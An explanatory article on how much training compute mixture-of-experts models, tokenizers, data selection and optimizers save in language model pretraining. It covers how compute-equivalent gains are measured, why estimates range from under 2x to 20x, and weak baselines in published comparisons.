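# How much mixture-of-experts, tokenization and curriculum learning save in language model training, and whether the savings compound

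## What a training-efficiency gain is and where the twofold figure comes from

A training-efficiency gain is a reduction in the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of quality. Universities and AI companies report such gains from new model architectures, new ways of splitting text into units, and better choices of training text. A common reading of the evidence is that no single change of this kind reduces computation by more than about a factor of two, though several published estimates are much higher. The twofold figure relies heavily on small experiments and a brief survey of other people's results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues.

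### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the long first phase of building a model, a program runs a huge body of text through it and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token from the ones before it. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a single character. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary.

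Loss measures how far off these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large text. A loss of 2.14 corresponds to a typical probability of about 12 percent for the right token, and a loss of 2.19 to about 11 percent. Lower is better, but text is partly unpredictable (many words could follow "she moved to"), so every model's loss has a floor above zero. Better training can remove only the part above that floor, which is called the reducible loss.

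Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens of text, the usual estimate is C = 6ND, which Patel and Han (2026) also use in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token to compute the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

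Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, it reads:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

In this formula, the loss cannot fall below 1.69. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the training text gets longer. Increasing either takes more compute, so each compute budget has a split between them that gives the lowest loss. These lowest losses form the compute-optimal frontier. By the formula, the best use of 10^22 FLOP is to train a model of about 5 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 2.14. With half the compute, the lowest loss is 2.19.

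So doubling compute lowers loss by about 0.05, or roughly a tenth of the reducible part. Small errors in loss therefore become large errors in compute. At this scale, a difference of 0.01 in loss corresponds to about 15 percent of the compute budget. The loss floor is also uncertain, because researchers estimate it by curve fitting and cannot observe it directly, and it varies with the dataset. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 for their own experiments and list published fits between 1.68 and 2.01.

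### The methods in question

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A dense transformer uses all of its parameters on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, which replaces the feed-forward layer, where most of a transformer's parameters are, with a set of parallel sub-networks called experts. A router sends each token through a few of the experts. Training compute depends on the active parameters, those that a single token passes through, and the total can be far larger. DeepSeekMoE, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion per token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion.

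A tokenizer is the procedure that cuts text into tokens. If it cuts the same text into fewer tokens, training on that text takes less compute, but what the model has to predict at each step also changes.

Data selection is the choice of which documents to train on. Patel and Han contrast two public datasets. OpenWebText, from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens, taken only from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, starts from scrapes of the whole web and filters them with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. A curriculum is a deliberate order for the training text, such as simple documents before difficult ones or the cleanest material at the end.

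### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare such different changes by converting each into the compute it saves. Gundlach and colleagues define this saving for an old method A, a new method A′ and a fixed measure of performance such as loss. If a model trained with A on compute C performs as well as one trained with A′ on compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of A′ over A at compute C.

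Suppose a laboratory trains a model with the old method using 10^22 FLOP, and the new method reaches the same loss with 5 × 10^21. Then f(10^22) is 10^22 divided by 5 × 10^21, which is 2. The laboratory can use the gain to train the same model with less compute or to train a better one. If it puts the full 10^22 FLOP into the new method, and the gain is still twofold at that level, it gets the model that the old method would have produced with 2 × 10^22. The formula above gives that model a loss of 2.09 instead of 2.14. The research organisation Epoch AI explains the common term "effective compute" as the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

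The same ratio has several names. Davidson and colleagues introduced "compute-equivalent gain" in 2023 for improvements made after training. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) adapted it to training methods. They divide the baseline model's compute by the compute of a more efficient model that performs equally well. Tian and colleagues call the ratio "efficiency leverage" when comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense ones.

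The more careful definition adds the C in f(C), which lets the gain depend on the amount of training compute. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, a constant gain shifts the whole curve left by the same distance, so one good measurement at any scale is enough to determine it. But the new method's curve may also have a different slope. The gain then changes with the amount of compute, and a figure for it means little without the compute at which it was measured. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network that processes text one token at a time, varies in this way. According to Epoch AI's reading of experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

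Authors also differ in which method's budget they quote. The C in f(C) is the old method's budget, whereas Krajewski and colleagues quote the new method's. The choice hardly matters for a gain of two, but for a gain of twenty the two budgets are more than a factor of ten apart. The gain is undefined if the old method levels off at a loss that the new one beats, because no amount of compute will then bring the old method down to the new one's loss.

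### How the figure of two came about

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which improvements accounted for that gain. In a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, they changed one component at a time, such as the activation function, the position encoding or the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Most of the gains were below a factor of two, though the team had not set out to find a ceiling. They did not test mixture-of-experts or tokenizers, and they ran no experiments on data, such as data selection or curricula.

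For mixture-of-experts they turned to the literature and settled on a gain of at most 2x for a fixed number of experts. Five earlier studies stand behind that number:

- Riquelme and colleagues (2021) compared dense and mixture-of-experts versions of image models and got slightly less than 2x.
- He (2024) reported a perplexity of 22 for a mixture-of-experts language model, against about 18 for a dense model with twice the compute. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better, and the gain here must be under two.
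- Li and colleagues (2025) described their model as approaching dense models with twice the compute, though they did not train at the compute-optimal balance.
- Tay and colleagues (2023) found similar scaling for the two designs, with noisy results.
- Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) reported 3x. Gundlach and colleagues gave this less weight because the study did not compare the designs at their best sizes for each compute budget.

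This is weak evidence for a general limit. One of the five concerns images. The only figure above two was given less weight because of a defect much like the one in Li and colleagues' comparison, which was kept. The fixed number of experts also matters, because Tian and colleagues find that the gain depends mainly on the share of experts active on each token. In their 2026 revision, Gundlach and colleagues add that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may bring improvements that depend on scale, but they say these fall outside the period they study.

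The tokenizer figure, 1.68x, comes from *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2023), which found that using an English-centred tokenizer on text in five European languages raised training compute by up to 68 percent. This is the extra compute per word when the tokenizer is badly matched to the text. It is not a compute-equivalent gain as defined above, because it does not compare two training runs that reached the same quality.

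For data, Gundlach and colleagues relied on the 2024 comparison of web datasets that produced the DCLM dataset. They interpreted it as showing that most common datasets are within a factor of three of one another at budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Their main totals include the 2x for mixture-of-experts, but not this figure or the tokenizer figure. They name data selection and tokenizers among the possible explanations for the part of Ho and colleagues' estimate that they could not account for.

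The twofold limit also does not hold for everything in the paper. Besides the step from LSTMs to transformers, Gundlach and colleagues credit the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data with a gain of nearly 10x at 2025 compute levels. "About twofold at most" fairly describes most of the small components they tested, but their measurements do not support extending it to mixture-of-experts, tokenizers, curricula and data selection.

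### Larger figures, and what to ask of them

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) disputes the 2x figure for mixture-of-experts, citing 7x at 10^22 FLOP from Tian and colleagues and 20x at 10^20 from Krajewski and colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 7x to 11x, also based on published results rather than their own runs. The DCLM team claims 10x for its dataset. Patel and Han measured 12x from data improvements at 10^19 FLOP, but that is the combined effect of six years of work on datasets, not the gain from any single method.

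Estimates for nominally the same change, from dense to mixture-of-experts models, thus range from under 2x to 20x. The studies differ in metric, baseline, scale and what else changed at the same time, and noise alone is unlikely to explain so wide a range. Evaluating any such claim requires checking all four differences.

Whether a technique shows a gain can depend on the measure. FlashAttention, which organises a transformer's attention calculation around the chip's memory layout, makes training 2x to 4x faster in wall-clock time, but Sanderson and colleagues count its gain in FLOP as 1x because it removes no arithmetic. Loss is an average per token on a particular text, so it cannot be used to directly compare models with different tokenizers, and it is a poor guide when the training datasets differ. Patel and Han therefore scored their models on ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, which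 adds noise and ties the result to those tasks.

Baselines deserve as much suspicion. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers proposing a method report markedly larger gains for it than later papers that include it as one benchmark among several. Their own experiments show how easily a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate a gain. Stochastic gradient descent, an older optimizer, did very badly with large batches of text, but trailed its modern replacement by less than a factor of two once they had adjusted its settings. The 11x gain at the top of the range from Sanderson and colleagues has an even looser baseline, because it compares the GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, with those used to train Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. As Sanderson and colleagues point out, the two models were trained on different chips and also differed in other algorithms.

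Most current uses of the twofold figure involve training runs much larger than the experiments behind it. Gundlach and colleagues ran their component tests at around 10^15 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the 10^22 FLOP in the worked example above. Their results carry over to larger runs only if the gains are constant across scales, which tests at a single small scale cannot show.

A change may save a different amount of compute when it is combined with others. Two changes that each save half the compute would together save three quarters if their effects multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues tested a combination by reverting four components of a modern transformer at once. Based on the separate measurements, the expected combined factor was about 3.5, but they observed 1.33.

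## How to measure a gain

To measure a compute-equivalent gain, researchers need a curve of loss against compute for each method. Each point on a curve requires a training run, whose result depends on the settings they chose. The same change can appear to give a gain of 1.1x or 2x, depending on how carefully they tuned the old method and where on the curves they compared the two methods.

### The steps in order

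The first step is to choose a metric. Loss on a fixed set of held-out text is enough when both methods use the same tokenizer and training data, as they do in most tests of architectures and optimizers. Comparing different tokenizers requires bits per byte, which is loss divided by the amount of raw text, and comparing different training datasets usually requires benchmark scores.

Researchers should also tune the hyperparameters, the settings that a training run does not itself learn, separately for each method, because the best values differ. They should spend as much effort on the old method as on the new one. The most important hyperparameter is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Others are the batch size, which is the amount of text used for each update, and the weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero.

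Researchers then train models with both methods at several compute budgets, using several model sizes at each budget because nobody knows the best balance of parameters and tokens in advance. They fit a power law to each method's compute-optimal frontier, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs. The gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs, at a loss both frontiers reach. Researchers also need to specify which cost they are comparing, because a method that reduces arithmetic may not save time or money.

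*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), for example, compares optimizers by how much compute they need to reach the same loss. Its baseline is AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, which scales each number in an update separately. Muon, an optimizer from 2024, transforms the update to each matrix of parameters as a whole. The paper averages the loss over the last 25 steps of each run. For each optimizer, it keeps the runs that reached a lower loss than any run with less compute, and fits a power law to them. By the fitted curves, AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a loss of 2.635. Refitting the curves on 500 random resamples of those runs gives an interval of 1.49 to 1.63. AdamW needs 2.01 times as much compute as the paper's own refinement of Muon, with an interval of 1.94 to 2.11.

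Those narrow intervals cover only the scatter of the runs around the fitted line. They would be just as narrow if AdamW's learning rate had been poorly chosen in every run. The fit also assumes a loss floor of zero, because the runs cannot determine any other value. This assumption does little harm within the range of the experiments, but it makes the fit unreliable for much larger budgets.

### What a difference in loss is worth

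Many papers report only that a new method reached a lower loss at the same budget. Converting that difference into compute requires the scaling law for the old method's frontier:

L = E + A × C^(−a)

Here E is the loss floor, and A and a are fitted constants. The reducible loss is R = L − E = A × C^(−a). Suppose the new method, at budget C, cuts the reducible loss by a fraction d. To match it, the old method needs a larger budget C′, where

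A × C′^(−a) = (1 − d) × A × C^(−a)

Cancelling A and solving for the ratio of the budgets gives

C′ / C = (1 − d)^(−1/a)

Gundlach and colleagues fitted a = 0.093 for their modern transformer, so 1/a is about 10.8. Cutting reducible loss by 1 percent is then equivalent to multiplying compute by 0.99^(−10.8), an increase of about 11 percent. A twofold gain requires a cut of d = 1 − 2^(−0.093), or only about 6 percent. If both frontiers have the same exponent, the compute ratio is the same at every budget, because the frontiers are parallel lines on logarithmic axes once the floor is subtracted.

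The compute gain calculated from a reduction in loss depends heavily on the exponent. The Chinchilla constants imply an exponent of about 0.154. At that value, cutting reducible loss by 1 percent is equivalent to using 7 percent more compute, and cutting it by 10 percent is equivalent to doubling compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Hoffmann and colleagues, who estimated the Chinchilla constants, used a different tokenizer and different data. The exponent from Gundlach's group agrees with a study by Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokenizer as Gundlach's group on slightly different data and found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Using an exponent from someone else's experiment can therefore make the calculated gain quite inaccurate.

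The size of a percentage gain also depends on whether it is measured against the total loss or only the reducible part. At a loss of 2.14 with a floor of 1.69, 1 percent of the total is almost 5 percent of the reducible part, and by the Chinchilla exponent it is worth more than a third of the compute budget. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a law that has no floor and an exponent of 0.05, where a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a 40 percent change in compute. The 40 percent figure is a first-order approximation, and the full power law gives nearly 50 percent.

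Small errors grow in the same way. If 3 percent of the baseline's reducible loss comes from a slightly wrong learning rate, a new method with no merit will appear to give a gain of 1.39x when a = 0.093, which is larger than several of the real gains in the next table.

### Single components in a small transformer

In their single-component tests, Gundlach and colleagues trained the 3.6-million-parameter transformer on about 72 million tokens (20 per parameter) from C4, a public collection of English web text. For each variant, they tried the default learning rate and values 1.8 times higher and lower, and searched further if the default was not the best. They then compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

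| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, both before the layer | 1.09x |
| Choice among three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05x |

Normalization rescales the numbers that pass between layers so that they don't become too large or too small, and RMSNorm is a simplified form of it. A position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, while sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed pattern of waves to the input. SwiGLU is an activation function with an extra multiplication, which lets one signal control how much of another passes through. It needs more parameters than the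 older GeLU, and the 1.17x figure is already adjusted for them.

Experiments of this size need little compute. The team ran its final experiments, including the larger scaling runs, in three days on eight V100 chips, which NVIDIA launched in 2017. At this scale a team can search for a learning rate for every variant, which is rarely possible at 10^22 FLOP. Testing a small model can also reveal that a gain comes entirely from a bad baseline, and it would be surprising if nobody had noticed an ordinary architectural component worth 5x at this scale.

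But these models predict text very poorly. At a loss of 5.3, they typically give the right token a probability of half a percent, compared with 12 percent at the loss of 2.14 in the earlier worked example. Going by the dimensions that Gundlach and colleagues list, about nine tenths of the parameters are in the table that stores a vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Most of the tested components act on the remaining tenth. The models also read only 128 tokens at a time, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on that length. Other estimates of that gain vary, with Sanderson and colleagues putting it at 1.7x and Biderman and colleagues reporting savings of 10 to 30 percent in 2021.

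Some benefits do not appear in this kind of test. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules help keep training stable, and a change that prevents a large run from failing can be worth far more than its FLOP saving at small scale suggests. Mixture-of-experts models are hard to study at this size because the router has to learn to spread tokens over the experts, which is one reason the team left them out. The table is good evidence that the components tested bring modest savings in small dense models, but it has little bearing on other kinds of change.

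### Single curves and fitted frontiers

The measured gain also depends on which curves the researchers compare. Gundlach and colleagues took their 1.33x for reverting four components at once from fitted frontiers, at a loss of 5.3. On the training curves of individual models, the modern version needed 2.7 times less compute than the older-style one.

A likely reason is that the loss of a fixed-size model flattens during training, and on a flat curve a small vertical gap corresponds to a wide horizontal one. The frontier avoids this by switching to a larger model when the smaller one stops improving. But the comparison with the LSTM went the other way, with 5.9x on individual curves and 7.9x on the frontiers, so there is no standard correction. The component gains in the table come from individual runs, so 2.7x is the fairer figure to compare with them when asking whether they multiply.

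The frontier reading also has a weakness here, because it extends both power laws below the range of the fit. The team fitted them to points from 10^16 FLOP upwards, but the modern transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at around 10^15 FLOP. The published exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, are rounded to three decimals, and that rounding alone makes the printed formulas consistent with anything from about 0.7x to 1.4x. A gain of 1.33x is close to the smallest this method can detect.

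Individual training curves are misleading for another reason, which *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. Most runs lower the learning rate towards zero by the end, and models tend to reach their best performance only when that decay is complete. Suppose a baseline and a new method are scheduled for the same number of steps, and the new method takes less time per step. If researchers compare the two when the new method finishes, the baseline is still in the middle of its schedule, with a high learning rate. A baseline with a shorter schedule might have done equally well in the same time. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing a budget, ending both schedules exactly there, and comparing only the final models.

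The ablations of Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, probably understate the gains. Since 5.3 is the lowest loss that every variant reached, the stronger variants must have passed it before their runs ended. With shorter schedules they might have reached it sooner, which would make the gains in the table somewhat larger.

### What weak baselines do

Several published speed-ups were based on such comparisons, so Kaddour and colleagues retested six methods on BERT and T5, two language models of an older type, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a single chip. Two of the methods skipped or copied layers to save computation, two were meant to pick the most useful examples for each update, and two were new optimizers, Lion and Sophia. Against a baseline whose learning rate had fully decayed, the gains mostly vanished. Copying layers helped at the short budgets, but its advantage in training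 loss had almost disappeared by 24 hours. Sophia's inventors had claimed a twofold speed-up, but Kaddour and colleagues found none, even when they didn't count the time its extra calculations took.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) took up the question for optimizers at larger scale. By then, published claims of a twofold speed-up over AdamW were common, but several of the papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, so an untuned baseline can account for an entire twofold gain.

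To fix this, they tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers by the same procedure. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change lowered it that much. They did this for models of up to about 500 million parameters, and used the results to predict good settings at 1.2 billion. In one of their AdamW examples, the search started from settings that already looked sensible and lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. By the conversion above, that reduction is equivalent to very roughly 15 to 30 percent of the compute, depending on the exponent and the floor.

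Giving every optimizer the same settings would not have been fair either, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. To compute each gain, the team fitted AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens at a fixed model size, then calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's loss.

No optimizer did better than 1.4x. SOAP, which also works on whole matrices, came closest to its advertised figure, which was only 1.4x. Its inventors were among the few who had run a separate search for the baseline. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best gains fell to about 1.1x and the average benchmark score no longer improved, with AdamW at 67.15 and Muon at 66.98 after the longest runs.

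The rival method can also be badly tuned, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that this explains the decline. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to model size using rules derived for each optimizer. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, another matrix method, then all kept a gain of about 1.4x over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Under the wrong rules, the gain disappeared quickly as the models grew. Wen and colleagues had checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters with a full search for AdamW. An error in the predicted settings for Muon would have made its gain look smaller than it was.

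The dispute remains open. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, again found a saving of about 10 percent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. The team's own variant, which holds the overall size of each parameter matrix constant, saved 20 to 30 percent. At 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, the variant's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. By the Chinchilla formula, that gap is worth about 1.8x in compute, far more than the gain measured at 1.2 billion parameters. But the team chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, and the constants in the formula come from other data. Some of the 1.8x may be due to a difference in tuning.

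Larger runs suggest that the advantage is real but don't settle its size. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA found that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters and trillions of training tokens. They transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the typical size of the updates. Qiu and colleagues consider that rule wrong for scaling Muon to wider models, so the tuning in these runs is also open to question. For Muon at around a billion parameters, the more careful estimates of its advantage range from 1.1x to about 1.5x, while Liu and colleagues, whose result helped make the optimizer popular, had claimed 2x.

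### Which cost the figure counts

Wen and colleagues measured the gain in tokens, on the grounds that a good implementation of a matrix optimizer adds less than 10 percent to the work of each step. That overhead makes only a minor difference to a gain of 1.4x, but an overhead close to 10 percent would cancel almost all of a 1.1x gain.

A FLOP count includes that overhead but not how fast the operations run. Kaddour and colleagues point out that the same number of operations can take very different times, depending on how many run in parallel and how often the chip waits for memory. Measuring training in hours accounts for these effects, but the result varies with the machine. Kaddour and colleagues therefore time a single step of each method on one reference machine and multiply by the number of steps, wherever the training took place.

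Comparing two methods after equal training time instead of equal amounts of text can change which one does better. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared the optimizers Muon and AdamW on language models of 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, using one A100 chip and a standard public implementation of Muon. After the same amount of text, Muon's test loss was 4.8 percent lower on the smaller model and 7.0 percent lower on the larger. But Muon processed text at only 38 and 47 percent of AdamW's speed, because its updates took more than half of the training time. After equal time, AdamW's validation loss was 3.6 percent lower on the smaller model and 0.7 percent lower on the larger, though the difference on the larger model was within the noise.

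The equal-time result is weaker evidence against Muon than it looks. Both optimizers had schedules of 5,000 steps, so when AdamW finished, Muon was less than halfway through and its learning rate was still high. Kaddour and colleagues describe this problem, and a Muon run planned to end when AdamW did might have closed the narrower gap. Akhtar and colleagues measured Muon's slowdown on very small models, with little text in each update. They cite work on an 8-billion-parameter model where the slowdown was much smaller, and they warn against applying their timings to large runs.

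A gain stated in money ought to include the cost of tuning, which a comparison of two finished runs leaves out. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 candidate settings for each optimizer and calculated the loss to expect from trying fewer. With one setting picked at random, Muon's expected loss, averaged over the run, was 13.7 percent higher than with its best setting, compared with 7.5 percent higher for AdamW. With ten settings, both gaps were below 1 percent. A laboratory that can make only one attempt at a large run might reasonably stay with the optimizer that is easier to tune.

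## How to judge a mixture-of-experts claim

Published estimates of how much training compute mixture-of-experts models save run from under 2x to more than 40x. Much of that range comes from differences in the share of experts used for each token, how finely the experts are divided, and the size of the training run. The rest comes from what the researchers held equal in each comparison and how well they tuned the dense model.

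### Routers and experts

In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores every expert using the token's current vector. It sends the token through only the k experts with the highest scores (top-k routing) and adds their outputs together with weights that sum to one. The router learns to score experts during training, along with the rest of the model.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then learn quickly while the others learn almost nothing. Load balancing counters this, usually by adding a term to the training loss that grows as the traffic becomes more uneven. Uneven traffic also reduces speed, because large models spread their experts over many chips and the other chips have to wait for the one with the busiest expert. When balance was poor, Tian and colleagues got worse losses, and their best design shifted towards fewer, larger experts.

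Many designs add a shared expert, which processes every token and can learn what all text has in common. Tian and colleagues usually got a worse loss without one. Above 10^20 FLOP, their best results came when shared experts made up about 8 percent of the active ones, and they recommend using just one. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, fitted a law to 446 experiments and put the best share at 13 to 31 percent. Loss differed little across that range, so a claim should seldom depend on the share chosen.

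Granularity, or how small the experts are compared with an ordinary feed-forward layer, matters more. Cutting each expert into four and letting each token use four times as many keeps the arithmetic per token the same but gives the router many more combinations to choose from. Picking 2 experts out of 64 allows 2,016 combinations, while picking 8 out of 256 allows about 400 trillion. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives a toy case with text on three topics in three languages. If each token uses one large expert, the model needs nine experts, one for every pair of topic and language. With two smaller experts per token, it needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages.

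The router has to score every expert, so dividing experts more finely also adds computation. Krajewski and colleagues saw performance fall in a small model with 4,096 tiny experts per layer, where the router had more parameters than the experts in use. When they timed another small model on an A100 chip, a granularity of 8 did best, and at 16 the routing overhead outweighed the benefit. Tian and colleagues define granularity so that the same expert gets half the value, so the two papers' numbers can't be compared without conversion.

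### One model, two sizes

Ling-mini-beta, a test model that Tian and colleagues trained at Ant Group in 2025, stores 17.5 billion parameters, including attention, but uses 0.85 billion per token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 384 routed experts and one shared expert. The listed dimensions imply about 2.4 million parameters per expert, so a layer stores roughly 900 million expert parameters. Each token uses 12 routed experts and the shared one, or about 31 million parameters per layer. The model has 20 layers, and its published totals are consistent with 19 mixture-of-experts layers and one ordinary dense layer.

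Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which gives the following costs:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training FLOP per token | Training FLOP for 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-beta | 0.85 billion | 5.1 billion | 5.1 × 10^21 |
| Dense, 6.1 billion parameters | 6.1 billion | 37 billion | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Dense, 17.5 billion parameters | 17.5 billion | 105 billion | 1.05 × 10^23 |

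The same arithmetic applies to larger models. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, needs 300 billion FLOP per training token, compared with 6 trillion for a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

Ling-mini-beta takes 21 times less compute to train than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but that ratio is not a compute-equivalent gain, because the dense model should perform better. Krajewski and colleagues based their scaling law on the assumption that a sparse model is unlikely to beat a dense one of the same total size. A dense model with 0.85 billion parameters takes the same compute per token as Ling-mini-beta and should perform worse. The gain therefore lies between 1x and 21x, and measuring it requires finding the dense model that reaches the same loss.

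Descriptions of sparsity can also mislead. Ling-mini-beta activates 13 of its 385 experts, or 3.4 percent, but 4.9 percent of its parameters, because every token also passes through the attention layers. It could correctly be called either "30-fold sparse" or "20-fold sparse", depending on whether experts or parameters are counted.

### The low estimates

Gundlach and colleagues base their figure of at most 2x on five studies, two of which deserve a closer look because they used different kinds of comparison.

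The 2024 comparison by He is the hardest to dismiss because it matched models by training FLOP, the same basis as the high estimates. Li and colleagues instead ask in the title of their 2025 paper whether mixture-of-experts can surpass dense models "under strictly equal resources". Strictly equal resources is a stricter test than equal training FLOP, and a method can show only a modest gain on it while saving a lot of arithmetic.

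Gundlach and colleagues treat all five as estimates of one constant. If the gain depends on the design and the budget, a cluster of results near 2x may only reflect the designs and budgets researchers had tried. Testing that requires experiments that vary only the share of active experts.

### The formula behind the 7x figure

Tian and colleagues fixed the number and size of the active experts, which fixes the compute per token, and varied the total number of experts from 2 to 256. At every compute budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the loss fell as the share of experts that were active shrank, and it was lowest at the smallest share they tried, 0.8 percent.

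They first searched for good learning rates and batch sizes separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. At large budgets, the mixture-of-experts models worked best with clearly larger batches, because each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch. A team that reuses its dense settings would therefore put the new method at a disadvantage, whereas the usual bias is in the new method's favor.

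From the fitted loss curves they calculated gains, and to these they fitted a formula. If A is the share of experts active on a token, C the compute budget and g the base-2 logarithm of the granularity, it reads, to a close approximation:

gain = (A + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761 × log10(C) − 0.117g + 0.0167g²)

The paper writes "log" without giving a base, but the bases used here reproduce both its headline figure and its best granularity of around 12. For an active share of 3.1 percent, a granularity of 12 and 10^22 FLOP, the gain is 0.0473^−0.649, or 7.2x.

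The base is below one for any sparse model, so a more negative exponent means a larger gain. Every tenfold increase in compute makes the exponent more negative by 0.0761. The constant 0.0163 limits the gain from sparsity, which at 10^22 FLOP would not exceed about 14x even with an active share close to zero.

Applied to four designs, the formula gives these gains:

| Share of experts active | Granularity | 10^18 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
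|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.1x | 2.5x |
| 12.5% | 2 | 1.6x | 2.2x | 2.9x | 3.9x |
| 3.1% | 2 | 2.1x | 3.3x | 5.3x | 8.4x |
| 3.1% | 12 | 2.9x | 4.6x | 7.2x | 11.5x |

The dispute between 2x and 7x looks much smaller in this table. A model that uses a quarter of its experts, as Mixtral does with two out of eight, gets about 2x at 10^22 FLOP. Mixtral's own figure would probably be lower, because its experts are coarser than any that Tian and colleagues tested. Sparser models with finer experts get several times more. An estimate of 2x can therefore be right for older designs and small runs but too low for newer, larger ones.

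The two right-hand columns are extrapolations, however, because the runs behind the formula stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Tian and colleagues fitted the formula without the measured gains above 6x, and it predicted those gains well, but they came from the same range of budgets. The researchers also varied one design choice at a time and assumed that the effects were largely independent. Their loss curves are power laws with no floor. Two such curves with different slopes keep diverging, so continued growth of the gain is partly built into the method.

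### One trained pair near 10^22 FLOP

To check the prediction at larger scale, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The models' final losses differed by about 0.01, although the dense model took 7.2 times as much compute to train. This result supports the predicted compute saving of more than 7x.

The paper is inconsistent about which model had the lower final loss. Its introduction says Ling-mini-beta did, but its training section says Ling-mini-beta nearly matched the dense model. By the Chinchilla constants, a loss difference of 0.01 corresponds to almost a fifth of the compute at this scale. The gain is therefore about 6x if Ling-mini-beta had the higher loss and 8x to 9x if it had the lower loss, well above 2x in both cases.

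A dense baseline that splits its compute poorly between parameters and text could exaggerate the gain. The Chinchilla formula puts the best dense model for 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP at about 9 billion parameters, and implies that training one with 6.1 billion on more text wastes only about 6 percent of the compute. The allocation rules that Tian and colleagues fitted themselves, however, imply that both models saw three to four times the optimal amount of text. That is common in practice, but it would mean that neither model is compute-optimal.

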